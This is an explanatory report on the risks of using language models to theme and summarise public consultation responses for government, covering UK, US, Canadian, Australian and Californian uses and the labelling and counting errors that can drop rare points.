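# Risks of using language models to summarise public consultations and citizen feedback for government

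## What is a public consultation for, and how were responses analysed before AI?

A public consultation is a formal invitation from a public body for views on a policy, normally before the body has settled it. A ministry, regulator or council publishes a proposal and some questions, waits a few weeks, reads the replies and then announces what it will do. Some questions have boxes to tick, which software has counted for decades. Others ask for free-text responses, which people write in their own words. Until recently, a person had to read these responses, or at least a sample of them. Governments now use large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for part of the reading.

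The volume of responses and the work of analysing them explain the appeal of using AI. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, a UK government team that builds AI tools, estimates that the government runs around 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, and that analysing them takes hundreds of thousands of civil service hours. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) estimates that turning free text into organised data typically takes more than half of a consultation's budget and can last months.

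### Forms of consultation

In Britain, the standard form is a written document with questions. In *Consultation Principles 2018*, the Cabinet Office tells departments to consult while a plan is still at "a formative stage", to avoid asking questions on which they already have a final view, and to publish a response within 12 weeks or explain the delay. The response should set out what people said and how it informed the policy. The principles themselves have no legal force, but the courts expect officials to consider the submissions they receive.

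A call for evidence usually comes earlier than a consultation and asks what people know about a subject. A minister said in a parliamentary answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that some exercises call for evidence on a topic while others seek views on the details of a new policy. The government's web publishing guidance, *Calls for evidence*, also separates the two and warns staff of possible legal consequences if they publish a consultation under the wrong heading. The Consultation Institute, a British body for people who run these exercises, sees no functional difference between them. There is hardly any difference for whoever has to read the responses, since both exercises produce a lot of free text.

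The American counterpart is notice and comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (National Archives text), a federal agency that wants to make a binding rule must, with some exceptions, give notice of it and let interested persons submit "written data, views, or arguments". It must then consider the relevant material and briefly state the basis and purpose of the rule it adopts. According to the US government fact sheet *Public Comments Make a Difference*, comments give agencies knowledge that only the regulated industries have and help them judge how likely a lawsuit is. Major rules can attract a huge number of comments. Chenok and Huth (2023), in *How Can AI Improve The Regulatory Process?*, cite a 2020 rule on environmental reviews that drew over 1.1 million.

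In a petition, the organiser writes the text and everyone else signs it, so officials mostly learn how many people care enough to sign. City feedback platforms collect a steady flow of small reports about problems such as broken streetlights or missed bins, mainly to tell a department where to send someone. Councils also run surveys to shape particular services. In 2018, Tameside Council, in the north of England, asked residents about their digital skills so that it could plan courses for them.

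The British government now wants fewer formal consultations. In September 2026 HM Treasury published *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), a letter telling all ministers to decide and act by default. Formal consultation would remain where a statute requires it, where skipping it would be conspicuously unfair, or where ministers see a good case for it. Three days later the Cabinet Office, in *'Box-ticking' consultations scrapped to speed up delivery* (2026), put the number of consultation duties in UK statutes at around 7,000, a figure it got from an AI tool. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *Policy Squared?*, doubts that the new policy will do much to narrow the duty to consult, which already arises only from statute or from the requirement to act fairly. Ministers say they will ask Parliament to repeal many of the statutory duties. Until it does, the duties will still apply and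 someone will have to read the responses.

### Ten responses about Mill Street

In this invented example, a town council proposes to close Mill Street, its main shopping street, to motor traffic on Saturdays, and asks residents what they think. Ten people reply. The right-hand column gives the themes that a reader might assign. A theme is a short label for a point that responses make.

| No. | Response | Themes |
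|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good idea. The fumes on a Saturday are awful and crossing with a pram is frightening. | cleaner air; safer walking |
| 2 | Yes please. With no cars outside the library I would breathe easier. | cleaner air |
| 3 | I own the hardware shop. People come by car because they can't carry cement home, and Saturday is a third of my week's takings. | lost trade |
| 4 | Keep Mill Street open! Closing it will kill our shops. | lost trade |
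| 5 | Keep Mill Street open! Closing it will kill our shops. | lost trade |
| 6 | Keep Mill Street open! Closing it will kill our shops. Also the minibus that takes my mother to dialysis stops there on Saturdays. | lost trade; access for disabled and ill people |
| 7 | I don't mind about the cars, but I use a wheelchair and my taxi has to stop at the pharmacy door. | access for disabled and ill people |
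| 8 | The cars will go down Orchard Road instead. I counted 212 in an hour there last Saturday, past the playground. My tally is attached. | displaced traffic |
| 9 | Oh, wonderful. Another brilliant idea from the council. | none |
| 10 | Mend the potholes first. | none |

Four of the ten respondents mention lost trade, but they all chose to respond, so this doesn't show that 40 per cent of the town is worried about the shops. People with something to lose tend to write in, as do people whom a campaign has reached, while residents who mildly like the idea mostly don't. Getting more responses doesn't remove this bias, even with 100,000 replies, because people still choose whether to respond. For that reason, the Department for Transport's internal guidance steers analysts away from phrases like "47% of respondents felt" and towards looser ones such as "a dominant view was".

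### Votes or reasons

Officials and respondents often disagree about what a consultation is for. In *Better consultations, better evidence*, a study for the UK's medicines regulator, Colson and Geeson (2017) interviewed eleven British civil servants, one contractor and ten outsiders who had responded to consultations. The outsiders tended to see consultation as a democratic chance to have a say, and some treated it like a petition. The civil servants wanted evidence, and said that one response with new evidence may have more effect than a hundred objections without any. Several could name a policy that had changed because of such a response. The officials were few and mostly from one part of government, but US guidance is similar. In *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells the public that the process "is not a vote" and that one well-supported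 comment may outweigh a thousand form letters.

In the Mill Street consultation, response 8 ought to count for a lot because it is the only one that includes a measurement, and it raises a problem the council can check and perhaps solve. Response 7 matters for a similar reason, since a taxi bay by the pharmacy might be enough to solve the problem it raises.

Not everyone accepts that preferences should count for so little. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American research and advocacy group, agrees that rulemaking is not a plebiscite, but argues that views and preferences are very often relevant to an agency's decision and points to the word "views" in the statute. Chenok and Huth, who stress substance over volume, concede that the number of comments may sway decision-makers on certain issues. Ministers also cite the balance of responses when it supports their case. The Cabinet Office,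 for example, complained that adding folic acid to flour was delayed because the government went on consulting "despite overwhelmingly positive responses". Within departments, Colson and Geeson found that communications staff wanted to know who felt strongly, while economists saw strong feeling as a possible sign of bias.

A consultation can be a rough count of opinions or a collection of reasons, and most are a mix of both. Which mistakes matter depends on which one an official wants. Overlooking one response changes a count by only one, but if the official wants reasons, that response could have contained the only traffic data anyone sent to the council.

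### The manual method

For a small consultation, one or more officials read every response and log each one in a table with a summary of two or three lines. Larger consultations need a method social researchers call thematic analysis, which begins with reading a sample of responses. The Department for Transport recommends reading 100 to 200, though practice varies, and some researchers keep reading until they stop finding new points. Researchers then draw up a list of themes from the sample, each with a description, debating the wording and merging or splitting themes as they go. They call this step theme generation and the resulting list a codebook.

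In the next step, theme mapping, human coders mark which themes on the list each response mentions. A team leader first trains them on the list so that they all interpret a theme such as "lost trade" the same way. They then work through the responses one at a time, giving each as many themes as apply. In a very large consultation, they may code only a sample. Someone counts how often each theme was marked, and an official writes the report, going back to the responses for quotations. The report informs the advice to ministers and the government's published reply.

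Departments sometimes hire contractors to log and code responses, as the Department of Health has done. This distances officials from what the public wrote. Colson and Geeson found that most officials in charge of a policy worked from a summary and did not read all the responses themselves. Decision-makers were therefore already relying on other people's summaries of the public's views before AI.

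Analysts also have to decide how to handle duplicates. Responses 4, 5 and 6 are campaign responses, meaning identical or similar replies that an organisation has prompted people to send. American agencies may group such letters, according to Brookings' *How to effectively comment on* (2018). In Colson and Geeson's interviews, some British teams set the copies aside, read the standard text once and noted how many had arrived. Others read every copy in case someone had edited it, which took a great deal of time. In the Mill Street example, a council that reads the standard letter only once misses the dialysis minibus and counts one response about disabled access instead of two.

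### Where the manual method goes wrong

The list of themes can only include points raised in the sample. If the council's analyst had started from responses 1, 3, 4 and 9, the list would have covered air, walking and trade, with no heading for the wheelchair user. A coder who reached response 7 would have had to put it under a theme that didn't fit, leave it under "other", or ask the team to reopen the list and recheck the earlier responses. A larger sample is less likely to miss a point, but it still can. If one respondent in a hundred makes a point, a random sample of 100 responses will miss it about 37 per cent of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times), and a sample of 200 about 13 per cent.

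Coders also disagree, and often neither of them is wrong. Response 2 could be about fumes or about relief from danger. A coder who takes "breathe easier" as a figure of speech will move it to safer walking, and the two themes then swap places in the ranking. Response 9 is sarcastic, but a literal-minded reader could log it as support. Such differences are common. When the Incubator for AI had pairs of people check the same tool-suggested labels, the two ended up with identical sets of themes for only 65 per cent of responses. A tired coder on their six-hundredth answer about parking probably reads less carefully than at the start, and this probably affects badly written answers most. In research for the Department for Transport, members of the public worried that AI would misread poor English, then observed that human analysts might too.

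Responses tend to arrive together just before the deadline, and officials have a fixed period in which to deal with them and draft the government's reply. The civil servants Colson and Geeson interviewed said this often cut short the part that makes a consultation valuable, which is thinking about the points raised and testing the proposal against them. Some worried that the hurry produced bland, high-level summaries. Respondents had noticed, and some asked whether anyone had read their replies.

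### Labelling and summarising

A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next likely word, and it writes by making these predictions one after another. Developers then train it further, partly on people's judgements of its answers, so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful output. Older software could group responses with similar wording, but a person still had to work out what each group had in common. With a language model, an official can supply a response and a list of themes, ask in ordinary English which themes apply, and get an answer in ordinary English.

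That request is for labelling, which produces a grid. The grid for Mill Street would have ten rows, one for each response, and five columns, one for each theme, with a mark wherever a theme applies. Anyone who doubts a mark can check it against the response in that row, and counting the marks is ordinary arithmetic.

An official can also ask the model for a prose summary, which has no cells to check. Given the ten responses, a model or a hurried official might write, "Respondents were mainly worried about the effect on shops, although some welcomed cleaner air." That is fair, but it omits the wheelchair user, the minibus and the count on Orchard Road, and a councillor who read only that sentence would have no reason to look for them. If the sentence had added that residents objected to losing parking spaces, the councillor would have to read all ten responses, which takes a minute, to discover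 that nobody had mentioned parking.

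## Where do governments use language models to read public responses?

In most of the uses that governments have documented, models label the responses and officials still write the report. The British government has published the most about this, partly because it builds its own tools. Some public bodies elsewhere also use models to summarise responses, and one office of the US Environmental Protection Agency is testing AI that drafts the agency's replies.

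British departments had already tried parts of this process. In its review of earlier work, the Department for Transport describes two examples from 2024. The health department grouped similar responses about smoking and vaping using topic modelling, an older statistical method, and officials named each group after reading sample quotations. For the Big Listen, a consultation by the schools inspectorate Ofsted, analysts had a language model suggest themes and checked each one by reading the 20 sentences most similar to it. They did not map the themes to individual responses.

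### Consult

The Incubator for AI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built a tool named Consult for departments across government. According to DSIT's official transparency record, *Consult*, the tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model in May 2025 and had only a few test users. DSIT described its output as a guide for civil servants, who could change any label and were expected to check the results before using them in a report. It also acknowledged legal concerns about how to adopt AI while ensuring that officials still properly read and consider every response.

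The AI tool Consult was first used live earlier in 2025, on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The consultation drew over 2,000 responses to six free-text questions, according to Government Transformation's *Government trials AI to cut £20m Consultation costs and save 75,000 workdays*. Consult proposed themes, Scottish officials checked and refined them, and the tool then sorted the responses. Because this was the first live use, officials also reviewed every response themselves, so the tool saved them no reading. The UK government announced that an AI tool had "summarised what the public have told the government". Respondents could easily take that to mean that the tool had written the account of their views, when it had sorted their responses under headings.

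The next use, by the Independent Water Commission, was much larger. The government set up the commission to review the water industry in England and Wales, and its call for evidence, which had 73 questions, ran from February to April 2025. The commission received 50,114 responses (Independent Water Commission, 2025). Only 1,769 came directly, through the consultation website, by email or by post. The other 48,345 came through four campaigns by environmental and campaigning groups.

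The Commission's staff used Consult to help identify themes in the free-text answers that followed the official questionnaire. Two of the campaigns had run surveys based on that questionnaire, and the Commission added their answers to the main analysis wherever the questions matched. It considered the other two campaigns separately, one because every response followed the same template and the other because its survey asked different questions. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities. The Commission said in its methodology section that it had used a government AI tool, which it named in a footnote, and that staff had compared the tool's output with the work of human reviewers on a sample of responses.

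UK officials were less careful in their own publicity. In *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, from October 2025, they said that Consult had sorted over 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours for £240, and that experts had needed only 22 hours to check the results. They also said it had helped speed up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. The 50,000 figure counts everyone who responded, including the roughly 4,100 people in the two campaigns that the Commission kept out of its main analysis. Officials also reported a smaller use, on a call for evidence about digital inclusion with 800 respondents, but gave no cost or checking time for it.

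Consult's most closely checked use was on *Pathways to Work*, a set of proposals from the Department for Work and Pensions to change disability benefits and employment support. The department received 47,983 replies, according to Benefits and Work, a website for benefit claimants, but only 14,763 answered the department's own questions. Most of the rest answered other organisations' surveys, which covered matters the official questions left out.

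While the consultation was still open, the Incubator for AI ran a trial to help the department decide whether to use Consult. The tool labelled 87,738 answers to the 17 free-text questions, and 125 people checked the labels. Two people independently checked each of 17,000 answers, and one person checked each of the rest. The median check took 19 seconds. At that rate the checks would have taken about 550 hours of staff time, but the true figure must be higher because about a fifth of them took over a minute.

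The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* describes how officials used the tool Consult. Consult produced a long list of themes for each question, and policy staff added to it, split or merged themes, and agreed a shorter list. Sometimes they kept an uncommon theme because they thought it particularly important. Consult then matched the final themes to the responses and displayed the results on a dashboard, where officials could search the original text by theme or type of respondent.

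The department disclosed all this in an annex and published the full evaluation alongside it. It also published a table of the ten most common themes for almost every free-text question, but these tables leave out a lot. For the last question, about how a scheme that pays for support at work should operate, the most common theme appeared in 1,098 responses, or 19 per cent. A row marked "Other" accounted for 3,612, or 64 per cent, and the table does not show what those respondents wanted.

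Consult isn't yet a routine service. DSIT tells civil servants in *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* that it cannot take on new consultations for now and is testing the tool on a small number of live ones. It opened a waitlist in July 2026 because demand exceeded capacity, and the UK government's *Consult* (2026) sets out plans for a full rollout across government in 2027. DSIT had hoped that cheaper analysis might allow departments to run more consultations, but they may be running fewer by the time the tool is widely available if ministers carry out their plan to cut back on formal consultation.

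### The transport department's tool

The Department for Transport runs about 55 consultations and calls for evidence a year. It developed its Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. CAT runs on Google's Gemini models. Like Consult, it generates themes and maps them to responses. It also separately lists rare points that could matter for policy, which the department calls "golden insights".

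The department says that CAT has analysed 200,000 responses. These are answers to individual questions, so someone who answered six questions counts six times. They came from four exercises of very different sizes:

| Exercise | Questions | Average answers per question | Average words per answer | Labels that people checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation on driving-test booking rules | 6 | 25,600 | 28 | 100 answers per question |
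| Call for ideas on a national transport strategy | 19 | 2,300 | 89 | no formal check in the pilot |
| Call for evidence on net zero ports | 6 | 34 | 260 | every answer |
| Survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine | 1 | 377 | 71 | 120 answers |

The driving-test consultation supplied about 154,000 of the answers, more than three-quarters of the total, and most were only a sentence or two long. The department's experience with long, technical submissions comes from the ports consultation, where each question drew about 34 answers and staff could read them all. Officials also tried CAT on a fifth consultation, about the railways, but only to cross-check themes they had already found by hand.

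Staff compared the proposed themes with a random sample of the responses, or with all of them in the small ports exercise, and reworded, merged, deleted or added themes where necessary. The 15 users who gave feedback reported spending an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses. Checking the labels on individual responses is optional. For the driving-test consultation, a social researcher checked 600 answers, about 0.4 per cent of the total. The department chose this approach because it thinks a missing theme does more damage than a misplaced label, and it gives officials the percentages as estimates with a margin of uncertainty.

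The department told the public about CAT through privacy notices, answers in parliament and a published action plan on AI. When the evaluation came out, it had drafted an official transparency record but not yet published it. Before building the tool, it also did small-scale research with members of the public through interviews and workshops. Participants were generally comfortable with the idea, largely because people would still write the final response to the consultation. The department also cites a 2024 survey by the Office for National Statistics in which 30 per cent of adults agreed that they would trust the government to use AI for some of its tasks.

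### The United States

American agencies paid people to sort public comments long before language models. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled at a 2026 panel that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Coglianese says that agencies have used software for some years to do this quickly and "rather effectively".

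US federal agencies must publish annual lists of how they use AI. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) 2025 list in *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (National Law Review, 2026). Two of the 82 entries concern public comments. Region 8, the agency's Denver office, is piloting generative AI to summarise comments and draft responses. The agency had not yet deployed the other tool, which would process comments on proposed rules and pick out "substantive material".

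Region 8's pilot gives AI a larger role than Consult or CAT does. An official can find and correct a wrong label, but a draft reply includes the AI's interpretation of what the commenter meant and why the agency disagrees, and a busy official may change little of it. EPA says the pilot's output is not the "principal basis" for decisions, so it does not class the pilot as "high-impact", a category that brings stricter controls. The lawyers concluded that EPA's use of AI is still "much more aspirational than real" overall, but warned that lower-profile uses such as these can have direct regulatory consequences.

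EPA has said that it may use AI to help read and respond to comments on "certain rulemakings and other agency actions". When *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2025) reported this in October 2025, the agency was rushing to repeal its endangerment finding, the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health, which underpinned its climate rules for vehicles. EPA completed the repeal in February 2026, but its earlier statement does not show that it used AI to sort or answer any of the comments on the repeal. Legal experts told Chemnick that relying on AI could make the agency's actions easier to challenge, depending on how it used the technology and what it disclosed.

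Some critics worry more about deliberate misuse than about mistakes. In 2025 staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, prompted ChatGPT to judge in under 120 characters whether humanities grants counted as diversity programmes, which officials wanted to cut. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, told the 2026 panel that officials could just as easily have a model discard every comment that mentions race. He did not cite a case in which anyone had done this. Officials could always throw letters away, but a filter can remove thousands at once without anyone reading them first.

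### Canada, Australia and California

Canada used language models to analyse what the public thought about AI. Its industry ministry (ISED) consulted for 30 days in October 2025 on a new national AI strategy. The Canadian Press' *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy* (2025) reports that the minister, Evan Solomon, said in December that an internal AI platform was translating and summarising the comments and that this complied with federal rules. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports more than 11,300 respondents and 64,600 answers to 26 questions.

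The ministry combined commercial survey software with its own system, which used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The system identified common themes and classified the answers by question, subject and sentiment. The ministry said that human reviewers "validated and refined" the results, and it described its reporting as thorough, unbiased and months faster than traditional methods. It also said that the system had to categorise at least 90 per cent of responses successfully. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* pointed out that the ministry did not explain what counted as success or publish the instructions it gave the models.

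ISED used the same approach on 32 reports from a task force of experts and published those reports in full, so outsiders could compare them with the government's summary. The law professor Michael Geist did so in *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026). According to Geist, the experts disagreed about how quickly and how broadly to regulate AI, but the summary presents trust in AI as a goal that everyone shares. He also found that the summary largely left out their complaints about slow government procurement and funding.

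This criticism has two weaknesses. Geist relied on ChatGPT and Perplexity to summarise the reports, so the comparison is partly between one machine summary and another. Ministries were also toning down awkward advice long before they had language models. Because the ministry published its summary without the steps that led to it, outsiders can't tell whether the models or the officials who edited their output toned down the advice.

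The Australian government was more cautious in a consultation on regulating AI in high-risk settings, which began in 2024. According to the OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026), an entry in a database of government AI projects, staff removed personal details from the submissions, let respondents opt out of AI analysis and used AI to help summarise themes. People still read every submission and checked all the output against the originals and an analysis done without AI. The entry does not name the consultation, but the description fits a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails for AI. That paper drew over 300 submissions, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses*, and a small team can read that many.

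The Australian project also ran into practical problems that the British press releases don't mention. Costs were unpredictable, staff had trouble getting the analysed data out of the software, and the work depended on a few technical specialists. The team judged that AI had helped staff identify themes more efficiently, but the entry gives no figure for the time saved.

California's Office of Data and Innovation used a language model to label comments from state employees, so the project was closer to a staff survey than to a public consultation. The model usually gave each comment four or fewer subthemes, but when it could not place a comment, it sometimes applied all 65. The team never found out exactly why. They looked for what those comments had in common, added detail to the model's instructions and labelled the remaining difficult cases by hand.

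### The case for using the tools

The simplest argument for using language models is cost. The Water Commission paid £240 to process about 50,000 responses, or roughly half a penny each. Horton (2025) reported a government estimate that officials would otherwise have spent weeks sorting them. DSIT says existing methods, which often involve outside consultants, take months and cost up to £100,000 per consultation. Even if the £240 leaves out some overheads, the cost of running the model is too small to matter much.

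The remaining cost is people's time, which depends on how much they check. Reviewers took a median of 23 seconds per response in the Scottish consultation and 19 on *Pathways to Work*. At those speeds, people could check about 3,400 to 4,200 answers in 22 hours, a small part of what the Water Commission received. Having people check every label would cost a department far more. The 22 hours also exclude the time the Commission spent reading the long submissions by hand.

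The larger claims about savings need more caution. The government has said that Consult could save officials 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million. But DSIT describes £20 million as the estimated cost of analysing all consultations, which the tool could "significantly reduce", so saving the whole amount would require officials to do none of the analysis themselves. DSIT's claim that Consult is 400 times cheaper than people comes from a test on a few hundred responses, in which the tool took three minutes and the human labellers took six hours. The comparison covers only labelling, not agreeing the themes or writing the report.

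The transport department expects CAT to save 50 to 70 per cent of the entire cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation (about 15,000 responses). The remaining cost covers staff time for reviewing themes, managing the project and writing the report. The department estimates that the pilots have already saved £0.5 million and 15,000 hours, and that using CAT for all its consultations would save £1.5 million to £4 million a year. The annual figure assumes that a typical consultation is medium-sized, although two of the four pilots had fewer than 400 answers to each question.

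Both estimates also depend on the department's choice to compare CAT with a team that carefully codes every response by hand. Compared with a team that codes only a sample, CAT saves much less money, but it covers every response, so no rare point is lost through sampling. A department can't claim both the full saving and the full gain in coverage for the same consultation, because if it would have coded only a sample, it would never have paid to code everything.

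Using a language model to process every response ensures that none is skipped because the team ran out of time, but the model may still miss some of what the responses say.

Supporters also argue that software is more consistent than a tired person. In DSIT's test, two policy advisers each worked through 600 responses and together made 29 procedural errors, such as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place. That is a rate of almost 2.5 per cent, and DSIT reported no such errors from Consult. Models can also make errors that no human coder would, as in the California project, where a model gave one comment 65 subthemes. But an error that odd is easy to spot in a table, whereas a skipped response may go unnoticed.

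Saving time could matter more to officials than saving money. Civil servants have long complained that sorting responses uses up the time they need to think about them. With Consult, a team can look at early results while a consultation is still open and start following up unclear points as soon as it closes. One CAT user said the tool let the team do more focused analysis. All 15 users who gave feedback were likely or very likely to recommend it, but they were the department's own pilot users. Nobody has yet measured whether officials spend the time they save on the substance of responses or on other work.

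CAT users reported saving time even on exercises with fewer than 50 responses, where the department required staff to read every response. They also liked having the responses in a consistent structure.

So far governments have kept the time saved rather than giving the public longer to respond. Canada's ministry finished its analysis months early after giving the public 30 days to answer 26 questions. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa objected that such short deadlines favour people with time and resources over small businesses, civil society groups and anyone with a full workload. A ministry that expects to finish its analysis in weeks could keep the consultation open longer.

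## How does a tool turn thousands of responses into a summary?

CAT and Consult break the work into many small requests to a language model. Some requests produce a list of themes, officials edit the list, and further requests label each response with the themes it matches. Ordinary code then counts the labels. A respondent's point can be lost at several stages before an official starts writing the report.

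The Mill Street consultation is too small to need such a tool, but its ten responses can be followed one by one. The steps below are CAT's, and the results for Mill Street are invented.

### Theme generation

CAT takes one consultation question at a time. It gives the model the question, the responses and some background, such as definitions of terms the model might misread. It shuffles the responses, splits them into batches and asks the model for the themes in each batch. The Department for Transport does this because a response's position in a long input can affect how well a model deals with it.

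CAT then repeats the exercise several times, with the responses in a new order each time. The department calls each pass an "analyst". The passes produce many duplicate themes, but together they give a more varied list than one pass would, which the department found improved the results. The passes are less independent than several people would be, because related models probably share some blind spots.

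Suppose CAT makes two passes over the Mill Street responses in batches of five. In the first pass, response 6 is in a batch with responses 3, 4, 5 and 10. The model lists "harm to shops" and "road repairs" but leaves out the dialysis minibus, which response 6 mentions after a campaign slogan. In the second pass, response 6 is in a batch with the wheelchair user's response, and the model lists "patient transport". A single pass would have missed the minibus. In a real consultation, each batch holds many more responses, so a point that only one person makes is easier to miss.

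The traffic on Orchard Road would be a good candidate for CAT's separate list of rare points, called golden insights. Officials can also ask for separate lists of themes from different groups, such as supporters and opponents, or organisations and members of the public. A list for supporters alone would stop the campaign about shops from crowding out the theme of cleaner air.

### Merging and editing the list

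Further requests merge similar themes and give each one a title and a description. How far to merge is a matter of judgement. "Taxi access for wheelchair users" and "patient transport" could reasonably become "access for disabled and ill people". A slightly broader merge would add the hardware shop's customers and produce "people who rely on cars". Every response would still have a heading, but a councillor who read "people who rely on cars" wouldn't guess that it included someone's trip to dialysis.

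The department ran into this problem when it tested CAT on old consultations. Some of the human analysts had used themes as broad as "Benefits (general)", while CAT had listed the individual benefits. So that officials can judge the merging, CAT lets them trace each merged theme back to the original themes and read a comment explaining the merge. The model also generates that comment, so the explanation needs checking too, as it may not reflect how the model produced the merge.

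Officials then read a random sample of responses and edit the list, along with the golden insights. They can remove any theme they consider unimportant for the policy. In Mill Street, an official might delete "traffic on Orchard Road" because another team deals with that street. This might be sensible, but the count of 212 cars would then have no theme to appear under.

The department built a calculator to suggest how many responses officials should read. To do this, the department simulated 200,000 reviews of imaginary consultations and modelled which ones found at least 95 per cent of the themes. For a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, the calculator suggests starting with 120 responses, which should give about 95 per cent confidence that no main theme is missing. Officials should keep reading if they are still finding new themes.

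That calculation assumes that every main theme appears in at least 5 per cent of responses, or 250 out of 5,000. The department acknowledges that the answer is sensitive to this assumption. As with the manual method, the sample can easily miss a rarer point, and the official would then rely on the model to have listed it.

### Theme mapping

CAT next checks every response against the approved list. It does this several times and keeps a label only if more than half of the runs agree on it. The department found that this majority vote improved the mapping, especially the ranking of themes by how often they appeared.

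Suppose there are three runs. For response 10, "Mend the potholes first", only one run assigns the label "safer walking", so CAT drops it. For response 6, all three runs assign "lost trade", but only one also assigns "access for disabled and ill people", based on the minibus. CAT drops that label too, and the count for access falls from two to one. When only one run assigns a label, the vote removes it whether it is a stray label or the only correct reading.

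Taking a majority vote across several runs makes a model more reliable on the responses it usually reads correctly and slightly less reliable on those it usually misreads. If a single run spots a plainly worded point 90 per cent of the time, a majority of three independent runs will spot it about 97 per cent of the time. But if a single run spots an indirectly worded point only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three will spot it about 35 per cent of the time.

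The department had hoped to warn officials about doubtful labels by using the probability that a model assigns to each word it produces. It dropped the idea because, in its tests, the model gave every label a probability close to 100%, including labels that human reviewers thought were wrong. It has since suggested having a person read responses on which the runs disagree, which would include response 6.

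### Counts, intervals and the written report

CAT's code uses the resulting grid to calculate the percentage of responses that mention each theme. It also calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for each percentage, using bootstrapping.

For lost trade on Mill Street, the code would draw ten responses at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and calculate the share that mention lost trade. It would do this 1,000 times and discard the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent of the results. The interval would run from about 10 to 70 per cent, around the original figure of 40 per cent.

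The interval estimates how much the figure might have changed if a different but comparable group of people had responded. It leaves out labelling error, because every draw reuses the same labels. If the vote removed the access label from response 6, that label is missing from all 1,000 draws.

A large consultation can make the interval very narrow without reducing the labelling error. If CAT gave a theme to 20 per cent of the roughly 25,600 answers to a driving-test question, the interval would run from about 19.5 to 20.5 per cent. But if the model had missed one mention in ten and added no false ones, the true figure would be about 22 per cent, well outside the interval.

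Officials who want to know what their own respondents wrote therefore learn little from the interval. CAT has already processed every response, so the main doubt is whether its labels are right. The interval also can't correct for people choosing whether to respond. The department tells users about CAT's accuracy results to help them interpret the figures, but some were still unsure whether they had to publish the intervals.

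The Incubator for AI publishes intervals for Consult's accuracy score. These estimate how much the score would vary if people had checked a different sample of responses, but not how much it would change if stricter or more lenient people had done the checking.

The written report can then leave out many of the points people made. The Independent Water Commission asked people what mattered most to them about the water system, and 361 explained why they had chosen "other". Its summary lists the five most common themes in those explanations, from nationalisation at 19 per cent to regulation and accountability at 9 per cent, or about 32 people. A point that 30 people made could be missing from that list, although it might still appear in the commission's separate summary of the long submissions.

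In Mill Street, a report on the two most common themes would cover lost trade and cleaner air. Although the tool had labelled all ten responses, the report would contain much the same information as the hurried one-sentence summary.

### How Consult differs

Consult's language-model steps are in ThemeFinder, a public software package, so anyone can inspect them. The Incubator for AI's *ThemeFinder* page says the package is still at a research stage and advises against using it for critical purposes.

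The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described how Consult works in its 2025 transparency record. Consult first adds background to the consultation question. It then classifies each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal and groups responses with the same stance into batches. Finally, it merges the themes from each batch and rewords them to remove any sign of support or opposition.

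Neutral wording keeps the list of themes from favouring one side, but it makes the counts harder to interpret. Under a theme such as "effect on trade", Consult could count a shopkeeper who fears losing customers alongside a café owner who hopes to gain some. An official would need to check the stance labels or the responses to tell them apart.

The code has changed since then. In the Incubator for AI's *API reference*, the technical guide to ThemeFinder, the main function doesn't include the stance step. By default, the software goes through the responses once, in the order supplied, in batches of 50, whereas CAT shuffles them and makes repeated passes. A department can change these settings, so a particular consultation may have used others.

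ThemeFinder then merges themes repeatedly until no more than 30 remain or merging stops reducing the number, and then does one last round. The guide says there is "no artificial target" for the number of themes, but the code printed beneath it sets a target of 30. If respondents raise 40 distinct concerns, the software will merge some of them. An optional extra step aims for ten themes and returns only those above a significance threshold, unless the user asks for all of them.

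For theme mapping, ThemeFinder sends responses to the model in batches of 20 and uses a single run instead of a majority vote. This means a correct run can't be outvoted, as happened with response 6, but there are no other runs to cancel out a stray label. The main function returns a list of any responses that the model failed to process during mapping, but no such list for theme generation, so an official might not know that some responses had contributed nothing to the themes.

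ThemeFinder flags responses that contain specific examples, data or detailed reasoning, but it has no equivalent of golden insights. On Mill Street, the flag should catch the traffic count in response 8, even if the official had deleted its theme. It might miss response 7, the wheelchair user's request for a taxi stop, which is rare and useful but only one sentence long.

Consult also leaves more of the selection to officials. In the Scottish trial, policy staff saw a shortened list of themes for each question, the longer list from before the last merge, and some example responses. They asked for changes over several rounds, including splitting one theme about all legally protected characteristics into a separate theme for each. They also wanted more evidence for each theme, so the Incubator for AI increased the examples for each from three to ten.

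Staff found this exhausting, partly because they couldn't change the themes after signing them off. They later labelled 14 per cent of responses "Other", often because a point had no theme on the final list. They found that most of these points had been on the model's longer list, but either the last merge or their own edits had removed them. Consult could also use the "Other" label, but it did so only 47 times, compared with 793 times by the reviewers, so its labels gave little sign that the list was incomplete.

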